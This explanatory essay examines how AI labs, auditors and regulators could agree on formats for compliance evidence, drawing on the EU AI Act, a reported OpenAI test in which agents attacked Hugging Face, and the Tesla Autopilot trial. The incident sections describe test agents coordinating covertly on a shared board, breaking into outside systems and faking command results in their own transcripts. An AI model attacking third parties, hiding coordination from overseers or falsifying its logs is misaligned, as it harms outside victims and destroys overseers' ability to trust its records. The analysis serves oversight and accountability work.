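# Agreeing on evidence formats before AI labs and regulators are in dispute

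## What is an evidence format, and why would anyone agree on one in advance?

An evidence format is an agreement about what a record contains, how software reads it, how an outsider can tell that it is genuine, how long its owner must keep it and who may see it. The subject has become practical because governments now require developers of the most capable AI models to assess and reduce their dangers, but have mostly left open which records would prove that a developer did so. Two such laws are in force. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to inspect general-purpose models and fine their providers, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks.

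Four parties handle the records. The developer, or lab, trains the model and holds nearly all the relevant records. An outside auditor examines what the developer did and reports to people who lack that access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims that assures others that the organisation's statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. A regulator, such as the Commission's AI Office, can demand documents and seek penalties. A court becomes involved when a developer contests a penalty or when someone who was harmed sues.

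Suppose a lab publishes a promise that, before releasing any model, it will run 400 trials to test whether the model can break into a company's computer network without human help. The lab also promises to withhold the model if more than 10% of the trials succeed. It releases a model in March, and in October a regulator asks it to prove that it kept the promise.

### Duty, evidence and verdict

The duty is the promise, or a statute that makes such promises binding. In October the lab hands over compliance evidence, meaning records or access that a developer offers to show that it met a legal duty or its own published commitment. The verdict is the regulator's conclusion. People arguing about AI rules often confuse the three.

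A lab may run all 400 trials carefully but keep no records, and then it cannot prove that it did its duty. Another lab may log every event but neglect the work that the log was meant to document. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) finds this distinction in the AI Act. Article 12 requires that high-risk systems allow automatic logging, and Article 14 separately requires that people be able to oversee such systems effectively, so a complete log does not satisfy the duty of oversight. According to a passage from the Act's Recital 71 reproduced in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), records also make a system traceable and allow others to verify compliance.

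*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) gives a more exact account of how evidence leads to a verdict. Let D be a yes-or-no finding, such as that the lab completed its trials before release, and let E be the record. Then E answers D if there is some procedure f such that f(E) gives the correct truth value of D in every case within scope. E therefore fails if a history in which the lab ran the trials and one in which it did not could leave the same record, because f must return the same answer for both. A memo stating that the model passed fails in this way, since a lab that had run no trials could have written the same memo. The problem also arises in practice. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter to EU leaders whose signatories complain that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations.

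The criterion applies only to findings about particular events. A record alone can't settle questions of judgment, such as whether 400 trials were enough or whether the testers tried hard enough to make the model succeed.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, distinguishes three verdicts that an auditor can reach on a claim that every action in some class met a stated policy. The claim is contradicted when the records establish a single violation. It is supported only when the auditor has evidence that the records cover every relevant action and each action conforms. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor should name the missing record. The lab in the example therefore needs a full set of records to be cleared, while one record can be enough to contradict its claim. Zhao adds that none of these verdicts is a legal judgment. A finding of compliance also does not mean that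 a model is safe. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes a statutory audit that checks whether a developer followed the required processes but not whether its models are safe.

### Four kinds of evidence, and the five parts of a format

The evidence comes in four kinds. A log is a time-stamped record that a system makes automatically during training, testing or use. An evaluation transcript is the full record of one test run of a model, including its inputs, outputs, written reasoning, tool calls and score. Metadata are data about a record, such as the model version, date, settings and author. The fourth kind is access to a model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training that make up the model, and to the systems around them. Anyone who has the weights can run, inspect or alter the model. Unlike the other three kinds, access lets an outsider produce new evidence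 instead of reading existing evidence.

Each kind of evidence makes up for a weakness in another. A score of 6% in a summary report could reflect a harmless model or a weak test, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that transcripts may show that a test relied on weak attacks or missed parts of the system. But without metadata, a transcript cannot be tied to the model the lab released. This is one reason *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists both raw logs from adversarial testing and the change history of training code and configuration files as evidence.

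A format has to answer five questions about any of this material. The table shows one set of answers that the lab and the regulator in the example might have chosen.

| Part of the format | What it settles | A possible answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Content | What every record must hold | The transcript of each of the 400 trials, with the date, the tools available, the limit on steps and a hash of the weights |
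| Encoding | How software reads the record | One structured file per trial, laid out in a published way |
| Authentication | How a reader can tell that nobody has altered it | A hash of the whole set, lodged with an outside auditor on the day of the last trial |
| Retention | How long the lab must keep it | Five years from release, and longer if an inquiry opens |
| Access rights | Who may read it, and where | The auditor reads everything; the regulator reads it at the lab's offices |

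A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. The auditor can keep the hash without holding the transcripts, and later use it to check that the lab has produced the same files.

Existing rules mostly address the content of evidence, not the other parts of a format. *NovaFabric* (2026), which presents a system for recording the runs of AI agents, surveys the AI Act, a risk framework from the US standards agency NIST and an international management standard, and finds that each specifies what evidence must exist without prescribing a machine-readable, tamper-evident form for it. Even on content, there is little settled practice. Six compliance experts interviewed for *AIReg-Bench* (2025) broadly agreed that there is no universal standard yet for which materials an assessor should consult. In *PASTA*, Yang, Kim and Yoon (2026) observe that most regulatory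 audits of AI systems depend on documentation, and that different people document different phases of a system's life, using templates that emphasise technical capabilities over legal obligations. Brundage and colleagues report that developers who give outsiders access to non-public information typically do so through bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

An evidence format is only part of a procedure for settling a dispute. Zhao calls a claim auditable when it specifies a policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the required records and their named writers, and a decision rule. The policy and period define the duty, and the decision rule determines the verdict. Only the records and their writers belong to the format, so two parties could agree that the records are complete and still disagree about what they prove.

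### The October dispute, with and without a format

Suppose first that the lab and the regulator agreed on nothing in advance. The lab sends a twenty-page report of 400 trials with a 6% success rate, well below its limit. The regulator asks for the transcripts. The lab deleted them in June under a routine policy of clearing test data after 90 days, so it offers to rerun the trials. The regulator replies that a rerun would show what the model can do in October but wouldn't show what the lab knew in March. The report also refers to the model by an internal codename, and the regulator asks how anyone can know this was the model released to the public. The lab provides an engineer's email as evidence. The regulator then asks for the test software, but the lab refuses because the software contains working attack methods.

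Everyone in this exchange may be acting in good faith. The claim can't be settled, so they argue instead about who should suffer for the gap in the evidence. Zhao leaves that question open, and it has no obvious answer once each side can see whom the answer would hurt.

Suppose the format in the table had been in place since January. The auditor recomputes the hash of the transcripts and finds that it matches the one lodged in March. The auditor then compares the lodged hash of the weights with that of the released model. If they differ, perhaps because the lab trained the model for two more weeks, the lab did not test the model it released, and the regulator has a definite breach to pursue. (Changing a single number in the weights changes the hash, so a sensible format would say which late changes require a new test.) If the hashes match, the parties know that the 400 recorded trials were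 run on the right model, and they can turn to whether fifty steps per trial gave the model a fair chance to succeed. That question may be hard to settle, but it is about how dangerous the model is, not what was in a deleted folder. The lab could still have run 500 trials and lodged only the 400 that suited it, and the auditor could not detect this from the hash.

### The argument for settling the format early

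The case for agreeing before a dispute rests on four premises.

1. Nobody can demand a record that was never made.
2. Before a dispute, neither side knows which rule about evidence will favour it.
3. Each side can estimate in advance what keeping and sharing the records will cost.
4. An agreed record narrows what is left to argue about.

If all four hold, both sides do better to settle the format early than to wait.

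The premise about missing records, though close to a truism, matters more for AI than for most industries, because so much of what a model does leaves no trace unless somebody arranges to record it. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) reports experiments in which AI agents did the work of a small licensed firm. In the runs without added controls, an agent gathered and then discarded 219 contacts whom the firm was not eligible to approach, and the only trace was a transcript that nobody retained. If a regulator had asked what the agent had done, the firm could have produced only a folder of sent emails. Tests are a partial exception, because a lab that has kept a model's weights can repeat them, and for some purposes a repeat is as good as the original. But a repeat cannot establish what the lab had done by the date of release, which is what matters for a duty to test before release.

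Costs are also easier to estimate early. Four hundred transcripts of a few megabytes each would fit on a phone. Staff time for removing sensitive material would cost more, but a lab can budget for it. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) argues that producing evidence as a by-product of the ordinary software pipeline spreads its cost over every run, whereas evidence reconstructed afterwards must be paid for again at each audit. In October, the cost of handing over a transcript also includes any liability it might create, and the lab can no longer separate that liability from the cost of producing the transcript. Early estimates are less certain for access to weights, where the main concern is the risk of a leak.

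An experiment on ordinary litigation offers some support for the premise about narrowing. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave 49 pairs of business students the same 27 pages about a motorcycle accident, assigned one student in each pair to the plaintiff and the other to the defendant, and asked both to predict what a judge had awarded. The pairs then had half an hour to settle, with legal fees added every five minutes. The plaintiff's prediction exceeded the defendant's by an average of $6,562 among pairs who settled and $41,800 among those who did not. An agreed record should make settlement more likely by bringing expectations closer, but the effect may be limited, since these students disagreed even though they had identical documents.

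The same research bears on the premise that neither side knows which rule will favour it. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes an earlier version of the experiment, in which some participants learned their role before they read the case and others only afterwards. The researchers expected people to find it easier to read evidence with a bias than to revise an unbiased estimate they had already made. Babcock and colleagues report that this earlier work established that self-serving judgments cause negotiations to fail. The lesson for evidence formats would be to choose the rules before anyone has a side.

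But labs and regulators already have sides, and this makes the premise the weakest of the four. The experimenters assigned roles at random, whereas a lab knows that it will hold the records and a regulator knows that it will ask for them. Some have also begun to learn their positions in detail. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a report that formal investigations of those two labs could open in December or January. Labs and regulators also expect to meet again and bargain with an eye to precedent, a situation that Babcock and colleagues concede their design leaves out. Both have reason to bargain hard now because, as Brundage and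 colleagues argue, early norms about access and disclosure can shape what later, more formal oversight can realistically demand.

The premise seems defensible in a more modest form, which is that neither side knows which records will help it in a particular case. The lab in the example would have badly wanted in October the transcripts it deleted in June, if they would have cleared it. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* similarly concludes that small firms' main exposure comes less from misbehaving agents than from being unable to show that their agents behaved. This uncertainty is probably enough to support early agreement on content, encoding, authentication and retention. It gives the two sides much less reason to agree on access rights, because the lab will nearly always want fewer readers and the regulator more.

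How much this weakens the argument depends on who is supposed to write the format. The other three premises do not require anyone to be ignorant of their own interests, so they still favour having some rule before a dispute, though an early rule may lock in tests that soon go out of date. But it becomes doubtful that the two sides would write the rule on access together, and a legislature or a standards body may have to write it for them.

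## What happens when a dispute starts and nothing was agreed?

Nobody had written such a rule by July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI held most of the records, as Tesla did in a lawsuit over a fatal 2019 crash in Florida. OpenAI invited outsiders to read some of its records, but Tesla didn't acknowledge that it had the crucial data until the other side had found a copy.

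### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into software and bring back a string of text as proof. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but many began leaving messages for one another on a shared internal server. Between 11 and 13 July, hundreds attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. When Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer.

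The two companies found the connection by comparing records. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal alert on 19 July led its staff to files that the agents had stored with a third company, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials in those files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response, and its investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's server and the same third-party account. Once OpenAI started looking, the companies took about a day to establish who had attacked Hugging Face, because each had evidence that the other could check.

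It was harder to establish what the agents had done, why they had done it, and whether they had tried to hide it, because only OpenAI held the records needed to answer these questions. OpenAI published its 37-page technical report on 26 August. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published a 91-page study, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another independent research group.

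### Two reports and their records

OpenAI's account covers the longer period, beginning on 20 April, when an agent first wrote a file to the server. It draws on server records, security alerts, recovered files and transcripts from training and testing. OpenAI also says it used AI to search millions of past runs for misbehaviour. Readers can check little of this. Forlini points out that the report is almost all text, apart from a table of events, and omits the prompt researchers gave the agents. Hugging Face's post-mortem, published in July, contains lines of code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI did quote some of the agents' messages and reasoning in a shorter companion piece, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

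Wijk and colleagues worked mainly from a copy of the message board, which had about 1.2 million entries, and from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems. They also could not question or rerun the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had encrypted it and blocked access to it.

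The investigators' three best-known figures come from different kinds of record. They counted more than 70,000 messages and files in the copy of the board. Agents had split files into hundreds or thousands of fragments, so the investigators reassembled them with pattern-matching software and found roughly 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages. Anyone with the same copy could repeat the count, although the result would depend slightly on what counts as one message.

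The figure of about 1,200 agents appears to come from the transcripts, since a text search for the board's address matched 1,196 of them. The figure of 700 agents taking part in the attack is less certain. An AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read the transcripts and flagged agents that had attacked Hugging Face or done something clearly in aid of the attack, such as looking for exposed credentials. A stricter definition of taking part would give a smaller number, but readers can't tell how much smaller without the transcripts.

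### Terms negotiated in the middle of an inquiry

METR had no power to demand information from OpenAI, so it relied on a private agreement reached on 29 July. The agreement listed seven questions about the agents' behaviour, and OpenAI set the period under review as 26 June to 13 July. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, later sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic.

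The investigators could describe the general terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Their private report to the company contained more than a hundred verbatim snippets of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI let them publish thirty, so they paraphrased others. They also stated at the front of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. That statement helps because readers can't otherwise tell whether a cut protects a trade secret or changes the account of what happened.

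OpenAI did not pay for the work, though it supplied computing credits, and the investigators used about $400,000 worth. The hope of being invited back was a subtler pressure. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew their report might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but readers have no way to measure how much this concern affected the report.

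The investigators and OpenAI also negotiated over what evidence OpenAI would supply. The plan was for two days at OpenAI's offices. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and later added about 200 more. To test whether this set was complete, they looked for the agents that had written 15 messages about the attack, and found them for three of the messages. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back for a third visit and gave them the 1,196 transcripts from the text search. With these, they could trace 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that had produced them.

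The bigger set changed the findings, because the investigators did not learn until the third visit that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. An inquiry that ended on schedule after two days would have relied on those transcripts without reporting the falsification. OpenAI deserves credit for extending the work, but it was free to refuse, and the investigators had told it they were willing to publish with the smaller set as long as they described the gaps.

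### Missing records and open questions

In early July, before anyone knew that the evidence mattered, the agents' traffic overwhelmed the server, and OpenAI rebuilt it, which cleared an earlier message board. According to the technical report, staff preserved the old server's storage. The report's timeline dates the first post to 12 May, so some record of that board evidently survived. But Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before the rebuild, so for their purposes it made little difference whether OpenAI still had the rest.

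The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct these within the time and computing power available. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent had learned the time, for instance by asking its computer for the date, and estimated the times in between. When they tested this method against known times, the median error was about 12 seconds and the largest was about nine hours. OpenAI did retrieve exact times for 20 actions as a check, so at least some of the information existed outside the transcripts.

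The agents' virtual computers also sometimes reset, which wiped recent activity from the transcript. The investigators estimated that these resets erased 3–4% of what the agents did after finding the board. Some transcripts also ended too early. Overall, the investigators believed they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

Several questions stayed open:

- Why did a large group of agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stop at the same moment early on 12 July? A log of what ended their runs would presumably answer this, but the investigators could only guess that some outside process had killed them.
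- Had agents deleted messages from the board? The investigators thought it unlikely, but OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained the kind of access that would make deletion feasible.
- Had the AI doing the analysis misled them? Many transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They noticed no lies but were not confident that they would have caught one.

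The two reports are hard to reconcile on the falsified transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent faked the result of a command. In one, the agent appears to tell its computer to print the word "REAL", but the computer returns "SPOOFTEST" because a hidden command ran instead. The examples they found were small experiments, but they could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI reports that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see.

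Both statements could be true. The agents seem to have failed to rewrite their transcripts, so OpenAI's logs may accurately record what passed between each agent and its tools, but they would still be wrong about what the computer had done. Or the graders and monitors may have used different records from those given to METR. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and neither document resolves the question. If the two sides had agreed on what a log was meant to record, readers could at least tell whether their statements conflicted.

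### Was the inquiry too limited?

Several commentators thought so. One compared the two reports with the preliminary report that US transport investigators issue after a crash, and argued that METR had lacked the time and scope to produce even that properly. Others complained that OpenAI had imposed restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. They wanted an outside body with full access and editorial independence, if necessary under a law that applies to serious incidents.

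METR's idea of a thorough inquiry also goes well beyond the seven questions. The Decoder reports that it would include searching training data to see how often similar incidents had occurred, and removing parts of that data to see how behaviour changes. Cotra told Axios, in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), that the industry needed agreed "rules of the road", enforced uniformly. She was talking about safety standards in general, but her own investigation illustrates the need for rules about evidence.

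The criticism seems right about scope but somewhat harsh about the facts. The investigators learned a great deal about what the agents did but very little about what OpenAI's staff did, and compliance usually depends on what staff did. OpenAI itself disclosed that an internal team had seen agents using a message board in late May, and that on-call staff responding to an alert on 27 June advised that there was no need to stop the test. Those facts would matter to any regulator asking whether the company had acted reasonably, but they come from OpenAI alone and fell outside the questions METR could investigate.

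### Benavides v. Tesla

In the Florida case, a Model S with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, ran a stop sign and struck a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was standing beside the Chevrolet with her boyfriend, and seriously injured him. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash (Correct)* (2025) reports that Tesla argued the driver was entirely at fault because he was distracted. To test that argument, the plaintiffs wanted the data the car had recorded just before impact.

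Accounts differ on why they struggled to get it. Electrek (2025), in a piece sharply critical of the company, says Tesla repeatedly obstructed access by directing the police towards other data, wrongly telling them that the contents of the car's computer were corrupted, and later telling the plaintiffs that the data did not exist. According to Value The Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*, Tesla said it made a mistake and honestly had not thought the data was there.

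In late 2024, about five years after the crash, the court allowed an outside expert to make a bit-for-bit copy of the memory in the car's Autopilot computer. The plaintiffs then turned to a hacker called greentheonly, known for recovering data from damaged Teslas. He found the key data within minutes of opening the copy, according to a Washington Post story by Thadani and Siddiqui quoted in FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in $243m ruling*. The copy also showed that Tesla had received a snapshot of the crash moments after it happened. Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its own servers all along, The Spokesman-Review reports.

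On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% to blame and ordered it to pay $42.5 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025). The article describes the verdict as a departure from earlier cases in which Tesla had successfully blamed drivers. The recovered data was key evidence at the trial, but nobody outside the jury knows how much the fight over it added to the award. Later that month Tesla asked the court to overturn the award, arguing that it would chill innovation and harm road safety (Fortune, 2025). A federal judge has since upheld the verdict, according to Neural IT's *$243 Million Tesla Autopilot Fatal Crash Verdict*.

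Unlike METR, the plaintiffs had a court that could order access and a second copy of the evidence in the wrecked car. In July 2026, Hugging Face's records similarly helped establish whose agents had attacked it. But a lab's safety tests usually have no victim with a second set of logs.

### Five ways for evidence to fail

Between them, the cases contain five distinct failures, and an agreed format would have helped with some much more than others.

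| Failure | Where it occurred | Could a format have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Not recorded | Where agents faked results, the transcripts did not reliably show which command had run | Perhaps, by requiring a separate log beyond the agents' reach |
| Not kept | Resets wiped parts of the transcripts | Largely, by requiring continuous copying to separate storage |
| Not shared | OpenAI's early selection covered about 30% of the relevant activity; Tesla did not hand over crash data that it held | Partly, by defining in advance the full set of records owed |
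| Not readable | OpenAI's transcripts lacked times for each action; the plaintiffs needed a specialist to decode Tesla's data | Largely, by fixing the layout and requiring a time for every action |
| Not believed | Investigators could not be sure that transcripts were genuine; Tesla's denials proved false | Partly, by lodging hashes with an outsider early on |

Agreeing on a format early seems fairly certain to help with keeping records and making them readable, because both depend on routine engineering that a company can do before it has anything to hide. Deciding what to record is harder, because someone has to foresee what will matter. A format written in the spring of 2026 might well have required a time for every action, but it probably wouldn't have anticipated agents that tampered with their own transcripts. Hashes wouldn't have solved that problem, because these transcripts were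 already false when the system wrote them.

How much an agreed format would have helped depends on why Tesla did not share the data. If Tesla did not know it had the data, a standard crash file, stored in a known place and listed in an index, would probably have prevented years of argument. If Electrek's account is right, a format would have deterred the company from withholding the file only if somebody could penalize it for breaking the format.

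## What have governments already fixed about evidence?

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The fine can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). California can seek penalties under its own law, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. These governments have settled much more about who may demand evidence and how quickly a developer must answer than about what the records must look like.

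### How the Commission obtains evidence

Under the Act, a developer that puts a model on the EU market is a "provider", and the Commission has three ways to learn what a provider has done.

1. Under Article 91, the Commission can send a request for information. It can ask for the documentation that the Act already obliges the provider to draw up, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance.
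2. The AI Office can open a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal testing, safeguards and procedures.
3. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do so.

The order matters most for ordinary compliance questions. Under the European Commission's published text of *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model to check compliance only where the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. (It may also evaluate the most capable models to investigate risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.) A provider with good records therefore has a fair chance of avoiding a compliance evaluation. But Article 92 does not define "insufficient", and a provider and the AI Office could easily disagree about it. An agreed list of records would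 partly define the word, since information would be insufficient whenever a listed item was missing.

### What an evaluation may involve

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, it entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the enforcement powers began. The Commission may ask to query the model through a programming interface, use it internally, read its source code, obtain its weights, enter the infrastructure that hosts it, and inspect or change the state of the system while interacting with it. Access may extend to every level that the provider's own employees have. METR's investigators had far less access at OpenAI in the summer.

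However, the Commission chooses from this list in each decision. The decision must specify the tools, components, conditions and deadline, and may set minimum connection speeds. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. A lab preparing a release in March cannot know which items the Commission will choose in October, or whether the lab's systems could provide them quickly.

The European Commission also gave itself the power to make a provider switch off any logging that would record the Commission's access, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. This is presumably because a provider that could read the test questions might train its model to pass them, or work out what the officials suspected. But with logging off, only the Commission can record what it did with the model, and the Regulation does not require it to. If a finding rests on the model's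 answer to a particular prompt, the provider has no log of its own to check. It can later obtain the documents mentioned in the Commission's preliminary findings, but it has no right to the Commission's internal documents, and it is unclear from the Regulation whether a full set of test transcripts would count as internal. A sealed log that the provider could open only after the preliminary findings would, in principle, meet both concerns.

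Finding independent experts is a more practical difficulty. Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission must consider any contracts between the expert and the provider over at least the previous 12 months, and any staff, ownership or resources they share. This is a sensible precaution, but the people who know how to examine a frontier model have often learned by working with the labs. The Commission must weigh such ties, though the rule doesn't require it to exclude everyone who has them.

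### How a provider files its evidence

Providers must send documents digitally and sign them with at least one Qualified Electronic Signature, which under EU law has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. The signature shows who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. Like a hash, it cannot show that the file was accurate or complete when it was signed.

The European Commission treats a file as not received if it is unusable, has a signature that cannot be verified, or contains malware. It must tell the sender promptly and allow time to fix the problem. The malware rule is harder to satisfy for cybersecurity tests, whose records may contain working attack code because the model's task is to write it. If a provider submits everything its agents produced, the file could legally count as not received. Officials and providers can probably arrange an alternative, such as an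 on-site inspection, but the Regulation doesn't set out how.

The rules become more exact when the Commission reaches preliminary findings against a provider. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply in writing and submit evidence, and the Commission may ignore whatever arrives late, though it can extend the deadline if the provider asks in time and gives good reasons. An annex prescribes what the reply must look like:

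- A4 pages, with numbered pages and paragraphs and margins of at least 2.5 centimetres
- a common font such as Times New Roman, in at least 12 point for the body and 10 point for footnotes
- no more than 4,700 characters on a page and 50 pages in all
- no glue or staples, if the provider produces it on paper

No comparable rule covers logs or transcripts. The Regulation does not specify which fields a transcript must contain, set a file layout, require a timestamp for each action or mention hashes. Evidence can go into annexes that do not count towards the 50-page limit, provided these are "proportionate in number and length". It is unclear whether a copy of a message board with 1.2 million entries would be proportionate.

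The attention to font sizes is understandable, because officials have to read written argument in every case, whereas the useful form of a log depends on the system that produced it. A procedural regulation may also be the wrong place for technical detail that could become outdated quickly. The European Commission can still issue technical specifications for transmission and signatures. Where a provider shares information live through a programming interface, the Commission defines the method and may first invite the provider to propose one. That invitation is the closest the Regulation comes to agreeing on a format in advance, but it applies only to live feeds.

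### Who may read the file

Of all the parts of an evidence format, labs and regulators seem least likely to agree on access rights, which the European Commission settled by writing the rule itself. A provider can see the Commission's file only after it has received preliminary findings. It then gets every document that those findings mention, with business secrets removed. A small number of named lawyers, economists and technical experts from outside the provider can normally read the whole file without redactions, sometimes only at the Commission's offices. If they join the provider or a competitor within three years of the end of the investigation, they must report the move and confirm that they no longer have the documents.

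This arrangement lets a provider's experts test the evidence without giving the provider a competitor's secrets. The Commission can also check claims of secrecy by requiring whoever supplied a document to justify each redaction, supply a version that is safe to share and briefly describe what is missing. If the supplier doesn't respond, the Commission may treat the material as non-confidential. METR and OpenAI had no comparable rule and had to bargain over which snippets of the agents' reasoning the public could read. Justifying every redaction in thousands of transcripts could take a great deal of work, though, and a format that kept sensitive material in separate fields would greatly reduce that work.

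### The Code of Practice

The most detailed European rules about content come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Providers can demonstrate compliance by signing and following the Code, or in some other way. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories complete a Model Documentation Form before they place a model on the EU market. The form covers the model's name, version, release date, architecture, size and permitted uses, as well as how the developer trained it, where the data came from, and how much computing power and energy it used. Signatories must keep the form up to date, protect it from unauthorized changes and retain it for at least ten years after the model's release.

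The form counts as an evidence format, at least for content and retention, but it describes the model rather than the history of its testing. In the October dispute, it would have helped establish which model the lab released, but not whether the lab ran 400 trials.

The AI Office would turn to the Safety and Security Model Report for that. Providers of the most capable models submit this report before release, explaining how they identified, analysed and reduced the risks, and what outside evaluators did. The Code comes closest to requiring transcripts in its rule that the report include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more.

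Five samples can show a reader how a test worked, but they are a poor check on its result. Say that 24 of the lab's 400 trials succeeded, which gives its reported rate of 6%. The chance that five trials drawn at random include no success at all is

(376 × 375 × 374 × 373 × 372) ÷ (400 × 399 × 398 × 397 × 396) ≈ 0.73.

Nearly three times out of four, then, the AI Office would see only failures, just as it would if the model had never succeeded. The provider also draws the sample, so the AI Office has to trust that it is random. The right to ask for more is therefore much more useful than the initial five, but only if the provider has kept the rest.

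The rules are less clear than they should be about whether a lab must still have its transcripts. The Future of Life Institute describes a duty to keep detailed records of safety and risk management for at least ten years. A lab that deleted its transcripts after 90 days but kept the report based on them might argue that the report was detailed enough. The Commission normally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, but each request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court. The ten-year rule for records roughly matches that limit. Signatories need to keep reports of serious incidents for only five years, so that period could end while a fine was still possible, although a provider would be taking a risk if it discarded a report during an inquiry.

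### The first requests for information

Mätzler reports that the August requests were titled "Simple request for information", and that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their obligations under Article 55. That article requires them to evaluate models, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect models from theft. In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the questions covered how labs stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model once the public can use it. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

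At first, Virkkunen did not name the companies that received the safety questions. She told Euractiv that the Commission had not written to every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them. In October she named OpenAI and Anthropic and said that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests, according to Inside IT. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that she also told the scientific panel that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

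Both American companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Constantin relays. Unfortunately, the available accounts do not explain what was missing, which would have given other labs the first practical indication of what the AI Office accepts as evidence.

Uuk reports that by late November the Commission had asked the two companies more questions: how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The two companies' incident numbers are comparable only if both count the same things. For example, hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face over three days, and a company could reasonably call that one incident or several hundred.

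The Commission has so far not gone beyond the first step. According to Stanciuc, a Commission spokesperson said in early December that it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

### Models still under test

The companies may be able to argue that the Act does not apply to the incidents, which would make the quality of their records irrelevant. The incidents happened during testing, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes a test environment.

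Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese-language legal commentary, lays out the definitions behind the argument that the Act doesn't cover unreleased models. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A provider is someone who places a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. If the duties to document, evaluate and report all depend on those terms, a model that nobody has released seems to fall outside them. Article 2(8) supports this reading by exempting research, testing and development before release. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service.

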